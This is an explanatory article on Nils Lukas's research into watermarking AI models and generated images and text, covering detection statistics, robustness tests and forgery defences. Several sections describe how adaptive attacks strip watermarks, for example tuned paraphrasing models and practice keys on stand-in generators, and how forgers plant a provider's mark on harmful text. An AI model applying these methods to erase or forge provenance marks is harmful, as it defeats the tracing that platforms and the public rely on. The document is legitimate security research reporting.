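# Nils Lukas on watermarking as evidence of where AI models and AI-generated content come from

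## What a watermark is and what it has to withstand

In machine learning, watermarking means hiding a signal in a model or its output so that someone with a secret key can find it later. A company might watermark a model that was expensive to train so that it can recognise stolen copies, or watermark the output of a public image or text generator so that it can recognise what the generator has made. Both uses are attempts to establish provenance, which is where a model or piece of content came from.

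Nils Lukas is a machine learning security researcher who has worked on both problems. Lukas finished a doctorate at the University of Waterloo in Canada in February 2024, advised by the computer scientist Florian Kerschbaum (University of Waterloo, *2024 Math Doctoral Prize winners announced*, 2024), and is now an assistant professor at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi. Lukas both builds and breaks watermarks, sometimes in the same paper. *PTW* (Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) proposed a watermark for image generators and an attack that removes it.

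### Model ownership and content provenance

Training a large model takes a lot of data and computing, so a provider has reason to care whether others copy it. Lukas, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *SoK*, studied image classifiers (models that sort pictures into categories) and the users who take such a model and redeploy it as their own. A thief can train the copy further, which changes its parameters (the numbers a model has learned), or, with more time, can train a new model on the original's outputs. In his doctoral thesis, *Analyzing Threats of Large-Scale Machine Learning Systems*, Lukas (2024) counts a model as a copy if its training used the original's outputs and as independent otherwise, however similar the two models are.

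In an ownership dispute, the verifier, who holds the key and runs the check, examines a whole model. With white-box access, the verifier can read the model's parameters and look for bits that the owner wrote into them. With black-box access, the verifier can only send queries and read the answers, so the owner needs a different kind of watermark, often a "backdoor". The owner adds some unusual examples to the training data, and the model learns unusual answers to them. The verifier later sends the same inputs to the suspect model and counts how many of those answers it returns.

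The verifier has far less to work with when tracing content. For example, the verifier may need to determine whether a particular company's generator made a picture found on a social network. The verifier has only that image, did not choose the prompt behind it and cannot ask for another. Lukas and Kerschbaum designed their watermark for this kind of content-only verification, which they call "no-box". The check requires the key but no access to the generator.

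Both kinds of watermark can make unintended use detectable, which may deter some people, but Lukas writes in the thesis that watermarking cannot prevent it.

### Keys, messages and the 40-bit test

A watermarking method consists of three procedures:

- **Make a key.** A randomised procedure produces the secret. Depending on the method, the key may be a string of bits, a set of images or the parameters of a neural network.
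- **Embed.** The provider takes a model, the key and a message, and produces a watermarked model.
- **Verify.** The verifier uses the key to extract a message from the suspect model or content, and calculates how likely it is that the extracted message agrees with the original by luck.

In the image generator work, the message is a random string of bits. Some methods have no message and detect only whether the watermark is present. The key in the image generator work is a neural network that reads bits from images. To embed the message, the provider adjusts the generator until that network can read the right bits in its images, while keeping the images close to what the generator produced before.

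The network will read bits out of any image, including a holiday photograph. So the verifier cannot simply ask whether a message came out, and has to ask whether the match is too good to be luck. If the message has $n$ bits and $k$ of them match, the probability of doing at least that well by chance is

$$p = \sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^n .$$

With 40 bits, an unmarked image should match about 20, just as 40 coin tosses should give about 20 heads. The formula gives these values:

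| Matching bits out of 40 | Probability of at least this many by chance |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.56 |
| 25 | 0.077 |
| 26 | 0.040 |
| 28 | 0.008 |
| 40 | about 1 in a trillion |

Lukas and Kerschbaum required a p-value under 0.05, which means at least 26 matching bits, six more than luck would supply. (Their paragraph on the threshold has "removed" where the sense needs "present"; their formal definition of the test has it the right way round.)

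A threshold of 26 is fine for comparing methods in a laboratory but much too loose for screening a platform. Its false positive rate, the share of unmarked images that the detector wrongly reports as marked, is 4%, or 40,000 out of every million. If one image in a hundred on a platform carries the watermark and the detector catches all of them, then among a million images it would flag 10,000 correctly and almost 40,000 wrongly, so four flags in five would be mistakes. A p-value of 0.04 means that 4% of unmarked images would match the watermark at least this well. It does not mean that the image is 96% likely to be machine-made, because that probability also depends on how common marked images are.

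The provider can require more matching bits. Lukas, Diaa and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Optimization for Adaptive Attacks on Image Watermarks*, limit the false-alarm rate to 0.01, which for a 40-bit message would mean requiring 28 matches and accepting about 8,000 false alarms per million. But a stricter threshold also makes the watermark easier to remove. Starting from a perfect match, an attacker has to corrupt 15 bits to fall below the 26-bit threshold and only 13 to fall below the 28-bit one.

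The calculation also assumes that bits from an unmarked image match a randomly drawn message at the rate of coin tosses. For stolen classifiers, Lukas measured the chance level instead. In the thesis, the thresholds come from testing 100 generated keys per scheme on unwatermarked classifiers, 30 trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures, and 20 on the larger ImageNet.

### Robustness and the attacker's knowledge

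Anyone can destroy a watermark by destroying the thing that carries it. A black rectangle holds no hidden message, and neither does a classifier that guesses. Robustness is therefore a claim about price: an attacker can remove the watermark only by noticeably spoiling the model or the content. Put formally, for a piece of watermarked content $x$ and any attack $\mathcal{A}$,

$$\Pr\big[\,p(\mathcal{A}(x)) > \kappa \ \text{ and } \ \mathcal{A}(x) \text{ is still of high quality}\,\big] < \varepsilon ,$$

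where $\kappa$ is the detection threshold and $\varepsilon$ is a small number. Both halves have to hold at once for the attack to count.

The meaning of "high quality" is less settled than the formula implies. The image work measures how closely the attacked image resembles the watermarked one. In the September 2025 talk *Adaptively Robust and Forgery-Resistant Watermarking*, Lukas (2025) proposed that the cleaned output must be better than anything the attacker could have got from a freely available model. This test is closer to an attacker's real motives, because someone who already has an equally good generator without a watermark has no reason to attack the watermarked one.

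Attackers, like verifiers, differ in their access. A black-box attacker can only query the provider's model, while a white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can retrain it. Anyone can have white-box access once the provider publishes the parameters. An attacker's access can also differ from the verifier's. In the generator paper, the verifier always works from a single image, while the attacker has black-box access in some experiments and white-box access in others.

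An adaptive attacker knows all three procedures of the watermarking method, but not the secret key, and tailors the attack to that method. The assumption is reasonable because Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft have all published watermarking code, as Lukas pointed out in the talk. In MBZUAI's *Challenging the promise of invisible ink in the era of large models* (2025), Lukas compares tests that leave out such attackers to testing a lock only on people who have never learned how locks work. An attacker who knows the method can make their own keys, watermark a weaker public model (a stand-in model) and practise on it before touching the provider's output. The attacker may still lack access to the provider's detector, which would show whether an attempt had worked.

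The terms "no-box" and "surrogate" change meaning between Lukas's papers. In the 2023 work, "no-box" describes a verifier who sees only one piece of content. *Optimizing Adaptive Attacks against Watermarks for Language Models* (Diaa, Aremu and Lukas, 2024; presented in 2025) uses it for an attacker who has no access to the provider's model while preparing the attack, as does the September 2025 talk. The difference affects how to read results, because a no-box verifier works under hard conditions and a no-box attacker is the weakest on the list. "Surrogate" means a stolen copy in the 2021 survey and the attacker's stand-in model in the later papers.

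### Forgery

An attacker can remove a watermark to hide where content came from, or forge one by putting a provider's watermark on content that the provider's model did not make. *Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection* (Aremu, Hussein and colleagues, 2025), which Lukas co-wrote, gives the example of an attacker who uses an open model to write text denying historical events or promoting violence, then adds a company's watermark so that the company appears responsible. If forgery is easy, a detected watermark is weak evidence of where content came from, even when the chance of an accidental match is one in a trillion.

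Under the strict cryptographic definition, a watermark is unforgeable if no efficient attacker without the key has more than a negligible chance of producing content that passes the detector and is not an answer the provider's model gave. Taken literally, this conflicts with robustness. If someone changes one word of a genuine watermarked answer, the result is no longer an answer the model gave, but a robust detector should still recognise it, even though changing a word such as "not" could reverse the meaning. For their experiments, Aremu and colleagues used a narrower target and counted only harmful content that the provider's model would have refused to write.

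In an ownership dispute, an attacker might construct a new key that fits somebody else's model and then claim to own the model. The remedy in Lukas's thesis is for the provider to publish a cryptographic hash of the key before releasing the model, on a dated public record that nobody can rewrite. The hash is a short code that fixes the key without revealing it. A key that appears only after the release then doesn't count as evidence of ownership.

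### The red-green text watermark

Images have millions of pixel values to adjust. Text has only words, and a reader notices a wrong one. The method that Lukas uses to explain text watermarks in the talk comes from Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. At each step it assigns a score to every token in a vocabulary of perhaps 50,000 and draws the next one at random, with high scores more likely to win. Lukas's example is the unfinished sentence "I saw a cat in the", where the candidates include "house", "street" and "bar". The watermark alters the draw:

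1. A function that depends on the secret key turns the last few tokens into a pseudo-random number.
2. That number splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list.
3. Every green token receives a small bonus on its score.
4. The model draws the next token from the adjusted scores, and the process starts again with a new split.

No word is permanently green. "Street" may be green after one phrase and red after another, so a reader sees no suspicious vocabulary. The verifier, who has the key, can recompute the split at every position and count the green tokens. If the green list holds a fraction $\gamma$ of the vocabulary and the text has $T$ tokens, ordinary writing should contain about $\gamma T$ green ones, and the test measures the excess in standard deviations:

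$$z = \frac{\text{green tokens} - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}} .$$

Kirchenbauer and colleagues illustrate it with a passage of 36 tokens and a green list containing one quarter of the vocabulary. The passage has 28 green tokens, where 9 would be expected by chance. That excess is more than seven standard deviations and has a probability of about 6 in 100 trillion of occurring by chance. They usually set the threshold at four standard deviations, which gives a false positive rate of 3 in 100,000. A 36-token passage would need 20 green tokens to reach it.

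The signal depends on the model having a choice of words. In the illustration, the bonus multiplies a green token's odds against a red one by about seven. This raises the green share from 25% to about 71% where many words would do equally well. But where a red word has a 99% probability, such as "Obama" after "Barack", the model still picks it at least 93% of the time. Computer code, set phrases and memorised passages therefore carry little watermark. In tests on 200-token passages that nobody had tampered with, the detector caught 98.4%, and the misses were mainly predictable text. Repetition can cause the opposite error, because a human writer who keeps repeating a pair of words that happens to be green scores too high unless the detector counts each pair only once.

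Companies now deploy related schemes. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text in which no list of words gets a bonus. The key and the preceding words supply the randomness used to choose between, for instance, "overcast" and "grey", and the verifier checks whether the sequence of choices fits the key. The watermark still depends on the model having a choice of words, and a match is still limited evidence. According to Anthropic, a match indicates that Claude was probably involved at some point, but it cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited, and the absence of a match does not show that a person wrote the text.

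Kirchenbauer and colleagues concluded that removing a red-green watermark from a long text means changing roughly a quarter of it or more. They worked through an example of 1,000 tokens, all of them green, with a green list of half the vocabulary. An attacker who changes 200 tokens can turn at most 400 positions red, since each token also determines the green list for the next. That leaves 600 green tokens, still more than six standard deviations above the 500 expected by chance. Editing this much by hand is tedious, but a language model can do it when asked to paraphrase. The small paraphrasing models that Diaa and colleagues tuned for the purpose evaded every text watermark they tested.

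## Lukas's evidence that robustness has been overstated

In the abstract for a PhD seminar at the University of Waterloo, Lukas wrote that the claimed robustness of existing watermarks is "often overstated", which makes watermarking hard to trust in practice. Lukas's complaint is that the inventors of a watermark would typically call it robust after it survived a handful of their own attacks. Since about 2019, Lukas and a changing group of co-authors have repeated such tests with stronger attackers, first on classifiers and then on image generators and language models.

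### Eleven watermarks for classifiers

For the survey *SoK*, Lukas and colleagues took eleven classifier watermarks from nine papers published from 2017 to 2021 and assembled 29 methods for removing them. Some were known attacks, some came from other areas of machine learning and a few were new. All the inventors had claimed robustness, but they meant different things by it. Three papers claimed it against any removal attack, and one claimed it only against attackers with limited computing power. The other five did not make clear whether their claim covered a thief who trains a new model on the original's answers, so some of the failures fall outside what the inventors had claimed.

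An attack counted as successful only if the verifier could no longer find the watermark and the stolen copy had lost at most five percentage points of accuracy. Because the result depends on the settings that each side chooses, Lukas and colleagues treated the test as a game. Let $V(d,a)$ be the accuracy of the stolen copy when the defender uses settings $d$ and the attacker uses attack $a$, with $V=0$ if the attack fails. The defender wants this number to be small and the attacker wants it to be large, so the outcome is

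$$\min_{d}\,\max_{a}\,V(d,a).$$

A watermark is robust if the value is zero, meaning that the defender has at least one choice of settings that no attack in the collection can beat. If a watermark fails this test, the failure can't be blamed on the testers' choice of settings, at least within the range they tried.

None of the eleven watermarks passed. On CIFAR-10, the thief lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. On ImageNet, the loss was at most two points for ten of the watermarks and three for the other, so all eleven would have failed even under a much stricter limit than five points.

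No single attack removed every watermark on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Lukas and colleagues write that the most effective attack removed all of them on CIFAR-10, but their table shows that one survived. On ImageNet, that attack failed to remove two watermarks, both of which other attacks removed. A combination of two attacks, run in sequence, removed all eleven watermarks on both datasets. A thief using that combination would not need to know which watermark the owner had used.

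The attacks were cheap. Training an ImageNet classifier from scratch took about 100 hours on one GPU and cost $43, while the most effective attack took 23 hours and cost about $10. Data was a more serious obstacle. The thief needed at least 500,000 pictures of the right kind, though not their labels, to remove a watermark from an ImageNet model by training a new one. When the thief had only pictures from a different collection, almost all the watermarks survived on CIFAR-10, and on ImageNet the thief could not produce an accurate copy. An owner whose training pictures are private and hard to replace is therefore in a better position than the headline result suggests.

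The survey's results are now old and concern image classifiers, so they do not settle how well an ownership watermark would work in a current language model. Lukas and colleagues pointed to fingerprinting as a promising alternative, but they did not conclude that watermarking a model is impossible.

### A fingerprint with perfect scores and a weakness

Fingerprinting leaves the model unchanged. The owner looks for quirks that the trained model already has and that its copies inherit. *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples* (Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum, 2019) used slightly altered pictures that lead the owner's model to a particular wrong answer.

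The difficulty is that a picture that fools one classifier often fools unrelated classifiers too. To find the useful pictures, they trained 18 copies of the model and 18 independent models, then scored each picture $x$ by

$$\text{Confer}(x) = T_{\text{copies}}(x)\,\big(1 - T_{\text{independent}}(x)\big),$$

where $T$ is the share of models in a group that give the chosen wrong answer. A picture scores 1 if every copy makes the mistake and no independent model does. The owner keeps the pictures that score at least 0.95 and later shows them to a suspect model.

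In a small test on CIFAR-10 models not used in the search, the fingerprint separated retrained copies from independent models perfectly, scoring 1 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. An earlier fingerprint scored 0.63.

The fingerprint that Lukas and colleagues built withstood almost every known attack, but two attacks defeated it. One was designed around how this kind of fingerprint works, and the thief trained the copy to resist altered pictures. The copy then gave the expected wrong answers only 15% of the time, far below the 75% that the owner required, and it was slightly more accurate than the original (89.75% against 89.30%). The other attack began with a model trained on different pictures, and it worked only if the thief also had CIFAR-10 pictures. The fingerprint survived when the thief had a similar but different collection.

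### Images: under one GPU-hour

Testing a watermark with attacks designed by hand requires an expert to invent a new attack for each watermarking method. If the attack fails, the watermark may be strong, or the expert may have missed something. For their 2023 paper on image watermarks, presented in 2024, Lukas and colleagues automated the search for attacks. A computer used practice keys that the attacker had generated to look for changes that would defeat detection while leaving the image looking the same.

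The provider in their experiment used Stable Diffusion 2.0, an openly available image generator, and the adaptive attacker used the weaker version 1.1 as a stand-in. The attacker could not query the detector. Preparing the attack took less than one GPU-hour and could happen before the provider deployed the watermark.

They tested five watermarks, including the three default choices in Stability AI's code for Stable Diffusion. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector recognised between 0.8% and 6.3% of marked images after the best attack on each method. The table converts those rates into counts for 1,000 marked images after an attack and 1,000 unmarked images. Its last column is the share of flagged images that carried a watermark.

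| Watermark | Marked images flagged | Unmarked images flagged | Correct share of flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-Ring | 52 | 10 | 84% |
| WDM | 20 | 10 | 67% |
| DWT | 8 | 10 | 44% |
| DWT-SVD | 19 | 10 | 66% |
| RivaGAN | 63 | 10 | 86% |

A flag from the DWT detector is not evidence of a watermark, because the detector flags about as many unmarked images as attacked watermarked ones. For all five methods, the lack of a flag is almost no evidence either way, since between 937 and 992 of the 1,000 attacked images pass as unmarked, and so do 990 of the images that never had a watermark.

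Lukas and colleagues also tried seven ordinary distortions, including blurring, compression, cropping and rotation, and found them ineffective. An inventor who tested only these distortions could have reported that all five watermarks were robust.

The attacker needed only one practice key. Lukas and colleagues saw this as a design flaw, because practising on one key should not help much against another if a method's keys differ enough. Two of the methods, WDM and RivaGAN, held up better against one type of attack, and the researchers suspected that more random keys were the reason.

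The experiment had some limits. The two generators were versions of the same product, and Lukas and colleagues did not determine how different a practice generator could be before the attack stopped working. They also had to change WDM by adding the watermark to finished images, because training a generator from scratch on marked pictures, as WDM's inventors do, could have taken 150 to 1,000 GPU-days.

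A public contest at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in December 2024 provided a further test. According to Lukas's slides, 77 teams took part. *First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge* (Shamshad, Bakr and colleagues, 2025) describes the winning entry, from an MBZUAI team that included Lukas. The contest had two tracks of 300 marked images each. In the first, the teams knew which watermarking methods the organisers had used, and in the second they knew nothing about the methods. The organisers set a stricter false positive rate of 0.1%. Their detector still found the watermark in 3.7% of the winners' images in the first track and 4.3% in the second, or about 11 and 13 images. It found the watermark in about 15 and 19 of the runners-up's images, so the result did not depend on one exceptional team.

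The contestants could, however, submit up to five attempts a day and see their scores, an advantage the attacker in the 2023 experiment lacked.

MBZUAI's *The watermark that wasn't there* (2026) reports that researchers at MBZUAI and Michigan State University used an attack called RAVEN to reduce detection of 15 image watermarks nearly to chance.

### Text: checking the headline figures

The best-known figures from the text experiments come from Diaa and colleagues, who tuned small language models to paraphrase watermarked text. Their attack had an evasion rate above 96% and cost under $10, and the provider's model was 46 times larger than the attacker's. Accounts differ on how many watermarks they tested. MBZUAI's article names four, but Lukas's slides give an evasion rate of 96.7% against seven.

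Both counts have a basis in the paper. The main experiments covered four watermarks, and an appendix added three more: SynthID-Text, Unigram and SIR. But Diaa and colleagues report the figure of over 96% for the first four. In the appendix, they tested shorter passages and used paraphrasers tuned against only two of the watermarks, neither of them SynthID-Text. They found that these paraphrasers still offered the best combinations of evasion and quality against SynthID-Text.

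The 46-fold difference in model size comes from a test on only one watermark, in which the provider's model had 70 billion parameters and the attacker's smaller models included one with 1.5 billion. The best text quality in that test came from an attacker's model with 7 billion parameters, one tenth the size of the provider's. In the test across all four watermarks, the provider's model had 13 billion parameters and the attacker's had 7 billion.

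Diaa and colleagues put the total computing time at under seven GPU-hours, with less than five to prepare the practice examples and about two to tune the model. MBZUAI's article gives under five hours for both steps. At the $2 per GPU-hour on Lukas's slides, seven hours would cost $14, which is slightly more than the advertised $10 but still an amount an individual could afford.

The same test on one watermark also shows how much the result depends on the choice of attack. The detector's false positive rate was again 1%.

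| What the attacker used | Marked texts still detected, per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Simple edits, such as swapping in synonyms | more than 800 |
| An ordinary 7-billion-parameter model | 382 |
| ChatGPT 3.5 | 139 |
| A small model tuned against a different watermark | 24 to 91 |
| A small model tuned against this watermark | 27 |

A watermark that looks robust against simple edits can therefore fail badly against paraphrasing. Much of the drop needs no specialised attack, since ChatGPT 3.5 evaded detection 86% of the time without any tuning. It also mattered little which watermark the attacker had practised on. Diaa and colleagues suggest this is because all the methods in their main tests hide the signal in the choice of individual tokens, so an attacker that learns to disrupt one also learns to disrupt the others.

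Longer passages usually give a detector more evidence, but they helped little against the tuned model. At around 500 tokens, the typical p-value was 0.10 after ordinary paraphrasing and 0.4 after paraphrasing by the tuned model. Unmarked text would average about 0.5.

### The case for adaptive testing and its limits

Lukas concludes from these experiments that anyone who claims robustness should test against adaptive attackers. Robustness is a claim about every attack, so a single successful attack disproves it, while a failed attack supports it only if the attack was strong. An attacker who knows the method can also do everything a less informed attacker can, so a watermark that withstands the first would also withstand the second. In the 2023 image paper, Lukas and colleagues accept either a mathematical guarantee or evidence that the watermark survives strong attacks as grounds for claiming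 robustness.

In the thesis, Lukas goes further, writing that adaptive attacks "break all existing watermarks", but the image experiments behind that claim covered five watermarks. They are a reason to distrust a watermark that has faced only weak tests, but they cannot show that every watermark would fail. Diaa and colleagues also did not test defences designed against their attack, so a later method might do better, for example if it were trained against the tuned paraphrasers.

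None of these experiments attacked a company's live system. Lukas and colleagues acknowledged this about the image work and added that attacking a real system would take substantial engineering effort. Diaa and colleagues tested the SynthID-Text method in a public research toolkit, not inside a Google product. A company might use different settings or combine the watermark with other checks. The experiments therefore show weaknesses in published methods, but they do not give a failure rate for any deployed service.

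Another possible weakness in the evidence is that some of the attacks assume the attacker knows the watermarking method. Lukas and colleagues acknowledge that a provider that keeps its algorithms private, such as the image company Midjourney, prevents adaptive attacks for as long as the secret holds. Relying on secrecy is risky because a company can replace a leaked key much more easily than a leaked method. Later results also weaken the objection. The NeurIPS winners removed most watermarks without being told the method, and the text attacks worked against watermarks the attacker had never practised on. Secrecy might still have helped against the 2023 image attacks, which relied on knowing the algorithm.

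The measures of quality are harder to defend. Accuracy is a reasonable test of whether a stolen copy of a classifier is still useful, but for images and text the researchers relied on automatic scores. The contest combined eight of them, and Diaa and colleagues used language models to judge text, while acknowledging that such judges are noisy and may disagree with people. Their main judge graded each paraphrase against the original prompt, without access to the text that the attacker had paraphrased, so it could not check directly whether the meaning had survived. The prompts called for book reports, stories and fake news, and they did not test computer code or question answering. A spammer might not care about a changed detail, but someone who wanted a precise technical answer would, and these experiments don't show how often the attack would spoil such an answer.

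## Lukas's case for watermarks as a limited deterrent

Despite these failures, Lukas told MBZUAI in July 2025 that watermarks "aren't useless; they're just immature", and added that cryptographers did not abandon encryption after someone cracked the first cipher.

The comparison with encryption is hopeful, but a watermark has to meet a harder requirement. An attacker can defeat a watermark by scrambling it, whereas scrambling an encrypted message doesn't make it readable. The history of encryption therefore doesn't show that a watermark can resist removal. In the September 2025 talk, Lukas left open the question of what assumptions would allow watermarks to be robust. *PTW* offers a partial answer, which is that robustness depends on what the attacker has access to.

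### Watermarking a finished generator

The generators in *PTW* turn a random list of numbers into a picture, for example of a face. Earlier watermarks for such generators required the provider to train the whole model from scratch. Lukas and Kerschbaum wanted to add a watermark to a generator that was already trained. Their method, Pivotal Tuning Watermarking, has four steps:

1. The provider trains the decoder, the neural network that serves as the secret key. By practising on many random messages, the decoder learns where a picture can carry bits with the least visible effect.
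2. The provider copies the finished generator and freezes the original, which is called the pivot.
3. Both generators receive the same random input, and each produces a picture.
4. The provider adjusts the copy so that its picture stays close to the pivot's while the decoder reads the right message from it, then repeats the process with new inputs.

The adjustment makes the following quantity as small as possible:

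$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{LPIPS}(x_0, x) + \lambda\, H(\hat{m}(x), m).$$

Here $x_0$ is the pivot's picture and $x$ is the copy's. LPIPS is a standard score for how different two pictures look, and $H$ measures the error between the bits the decoder reads, $\hat{m}(x)$, and the intended message $m$. The weight $\lambda$ balances LPIPS against $H$. The method needs no training pictures. On faces, it made its largest changes around the eyes and mouth.

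Tuning the copy took about half a GPU-hour, while training these generators from scratch takes between 158 and 1,456 GPU-hours, depending on the model and image size. The decoder adds about two GPU-hours, which the provider spends only once. Even counting those hours, training a new generator takes roughly 60 to 580 times as many GPU-hours as adding the first watermark.

Lukas and Kerschbaum measured the loss of quality by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares a set of generated pictures with a set of real ones; lower is better. On small pictures of faces, a 40-bit message raised the FID by about 0.3 from a starting value above 5. Longer messages reduced quality more. At 100 bits, the FID on animal pictures rose by more than four points and the watermark became faintly visible.

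None of the black-box attacks, which included cropping, blurring and compression, removed the watermark while leaving the pictures usable. Removal became possible only when the FID, which rises as image quality falls, reached about 30. An attacker who had the generator's parameters and 200 clean pictures, less than 0.3% of the training set for faces, removed the watermark with almost no loss of image quality. The FID rose from 5.40 to 5.47 for one generator and from 2.67 to 3.52 for another.

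### When a watermark can deter misuse

Lukas and Kerschbaum concluded that a watermark can deter misuse if users have only black-box access to the generator. They thought it was probably unsuitable for proving ownership of a released generator, because a thief who has the parameters can remove it. This applies to content-only verification, the only kind they tested. They also acknowledged that watermarking cannot constrain a provider who does not take part. Anyone with enough data and computing power can train and distribute a generator without a watermark.

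The later image attacks undermine the conclusion that an interface alone is a good reason to expect a watermark to survive. In those tests, the attacker did not have the parameters of Stable Diffusion 2.0 and still cut detection to 6.3% or less. *PTW* claims robustness only against attackers with limited access to a good generator of their own, and the later attacker had one, Stable Diffusion 1.1. That attacker also practiced against each watermarking method, while the earlier black-box attacks were mostly ordinary distortions. The later tests did not include the *PTW* watermark, so nobody in this line of work has shown that it would fail in the same way.

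The success criterion from Lukas's talk puts the stand-in model at the centre. Let $q_1$ be the best quality that an attacker could get for a prompt $\pi$ from freely available models. The attacker takes the provider's watermarked answer, alters it to get $x'$, and succeeds only if

$$Q(\pi, x') > q_1 \quad\text{and}\quad p(x') > \kappa,$$

where $Q$ is a quality score and the second condition means that the detector no longer finds the watermark. Suppose the provider's model would score 9 out of 10 on some task and the best open model 7. An attacker who removes the watermark and ends with an 8 has gained something from the provider's service. One who ends with a 6 has not, even though the watermark is gone.

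This is a sensible test for a provider that wants to know whether its own model helps people produce untraceable content, but it is less useful to a newspaper checking whether a photograph is real. An unmarked fake that scores 6 or 7 may be just as much of a problem for the newspaper, yet under this criterion it is not a failure of the watermark. As open models improve, $q_1$ also rises and the watermark has less to protect.

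In his talk, Lukas distinguishes two groups who might misuse a generator: highly capable actors, such as those running targeted disinformation campaigns, and everyday users with limited means. The case for deterrence is much stronger for everyday users. A well-funded group can train or adapt its own model, but someone making a fake picture on a phone may know nothing about watermarks, or may decide not to risk being traced.

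Knowledge and effort separate the groups more than money does, since the text attack cost about as much as a meal. Published tools reduce the knowledge and effort needed. Lukas and Aremu released their tuned paraphrasers so that others could test with them. An everyday user may not need these for text, because an ordinary chatbot's paraphrase evaded detection most of the time. Lukas's experiments measure removal, not deterrence. Measuring deterrence would require observing whether people misuse a generator less when they know that it marks its output.

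### Why not keep logs or use a passive detector?

A provider could instead store everything its model produces and compare suspicious content with the archive. Lukas objects that the archive would be costly to store and search, that users would lose privacy, and that the method does not work for open models. In *PTW*, Lukas and Kerschbaum add that people may avoid a service if they don't trust the company that monitors it. They suggest that the provider and users could agree on a trusted third party to run the watermarked generator without recording queries or tampering with the watermark.

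Passive detectors work without the provider's cooperation by looking for traces that generators leave by accident, such as odd textures or asymmetries in a face. Lukas's slides describe such detectors as unreliable and inaccurate. More fundamentally, the traces may disappear as generators improve, and an attacker can adapt to the detector in the meantime. A provider can still add a watermark to a better generator.

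The same slide also lists two drawbacks of watermarks: the provider must keep the key secret and must change how the model generates content. With open models, a provider can put a watermark into the model before releasing it, which it cannot do with a log. This advantage is smaller than it looks, because *PTW* itself showed that someone with the parameters can easily remove the watermark. Logs may also handle paraphrasing better, because a provider can search its archive for text with the same meaning.

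Aremu, Zhang and Lukas (2026) later complicated the privacy argument in *Watermarking Should Be Treated as a Monitoring Primitive*, which considers a provider that gives each account its own key. The detector then reveals which account produced a piece of content. Because the watermark travels with the content, unlike a log kept by the provider, an authority that obtains the detectors and the list of keys could follow an account across the internet.

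Aremu and colleagues tested twelve watermarks with up to 16 accounts. An observer with the keys attributed at least 96% of outputs to the right account. After training on up to 4,000 labelled texts per account, an observer without any keys picked the right one of 16 accounts 73% of the time for a red-green text watermark, against 6.25% by guessing. For the Tree-Ring image watermark, the figure was 91%. Few people publish 4,000 texts under a known name, and they do not assume that a typical user does. When all the accounts shared a key, accuracy fell to near chance. The privacy advantage over logging therefore depends on the provider not tying keys to accounts.

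### One random key per output

Forgery also threatens deterrence, because if anyone can put a company's watermark on harmful content, a person caught with marked content can plausibly say that somebody forged it. The danger grows with the number of watermarked examples an attacker has. In tests by Aremu and colleagues on a single-key text watermark, forgers got harmful text accepted at most 9% of the time with 100 examples and up to 79% with 10,000.

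Their defence gives the provider several keys. The provider watermarks each answer with one key picked at random, and the detector tries all of them. In Lukas's talk, no detected key means no watermark, one means authentic and more than one means inauthentic. An attacker who learns from a large collection of answers should pick up a mixture of all the keys. The forgeries then tend to trigger several keys at once, which a genuine answer rarely does.

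Checking more keys creates more chances for a false alarm. If each of four keys wrongly flags 1% of unmarked texts, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one does so is

$$1 - 0.99^4 \approx 0.039,$$

or about 39,000 texts in a million instead of 10,000. Nearly all of these would trigger exactly one key, so the detector would call them authentic. Aremu and colleagues avoid this by making each key stricter. To keep the total at 1%, each of four keys may wrongly flag only about 0.25% of texts. For a red-green watermark, this raises the threshold from about 2.3 to 2.8 standard deviations. In a 200-token passage with a quarter of the vocabulary on the green list, the detector would need 68 green tokens instead of 65. Aremu and colleagues found that the stricter threshold cost two to three percentage points of detection on genuine watermarked text.

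The next table gives forgery rates for one variant of the red-green watermark. It compares the new rule with a detector that uses the same keys but accepts any text in which it finds at least one of them.

| Number of keys | Forgeries accepted if any key is enough | Forgeries accepted if exactly one key is required |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 68% | 53% |
| 3 | 56% | 33% |
| 4 | 50% | 26% |

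Both parts of the defence lower the rate. Spreading the answers over four keys cuts it from 75% to 50%, and rejecting texts with several keys cuts it to 26%. Across the four text watermarks in this experiment, the rate with four keys was between 15% and 26%. It fell to 9% on one set of harmful prompts and 13% on another when the provider also mixed different watermarking methods. The abstract's figures, a fall from as high as 87% to as low as 1%, are the extremes. In a small image study with Tree-Ring, the rate fell from 100% to 2%.

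The mathematical guarantee is weaker than the best test results. If each of $r$ keys responds to a forgery independently and with the same probability $p$, the chance that exactly one responds is $rp(1-p)^{r-1}$. The attacker does best with $p = 1/r$, which gives 50% for two keys and 42% for four, and stays above about 37% however many keys the provider adds. The measured rate with two keys is 53%, slightly above the 50% ceiling. This may be chance, or the keys may not respond independently. The abstract for the ICML 2026 conference describes the defence as provably forgery-resistant if attackers cannot easily tell the keys apart. The October 2026 version adds the condition that detector outcomes are independent.

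Telling the keys apart is the main way to defeat the defence. An attacker who can sort the collected answers by key can learn from one group and ignore the rest. Lukas's slides show 68%, without a definition, for an attacker who knows which key marked some of the answers. In the corresponding experiment in the paper, 65% of forgery attempts succeeded, and the attacker's accuracy at recognising keys reached 92%. That attacker had up to 5,000 labelled examples per key, which Aremu and colleagues acknowledge may be unrealistic.

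However, the October 2026 version includes an attacker who needs no labels and instead sorts answers into groups by their word patterns. This attacker's forgeries succeeded up to 62% of the time against the Unigram watermark, where the green list never changes, and up to 45% against the variant in the table. The lower rates therefore apply only to attackers who fail to separate the keys. A provider would need a watermark whose keys are hard to tell apart before using the method, although Aremu and colleagues call it ready for deployment.

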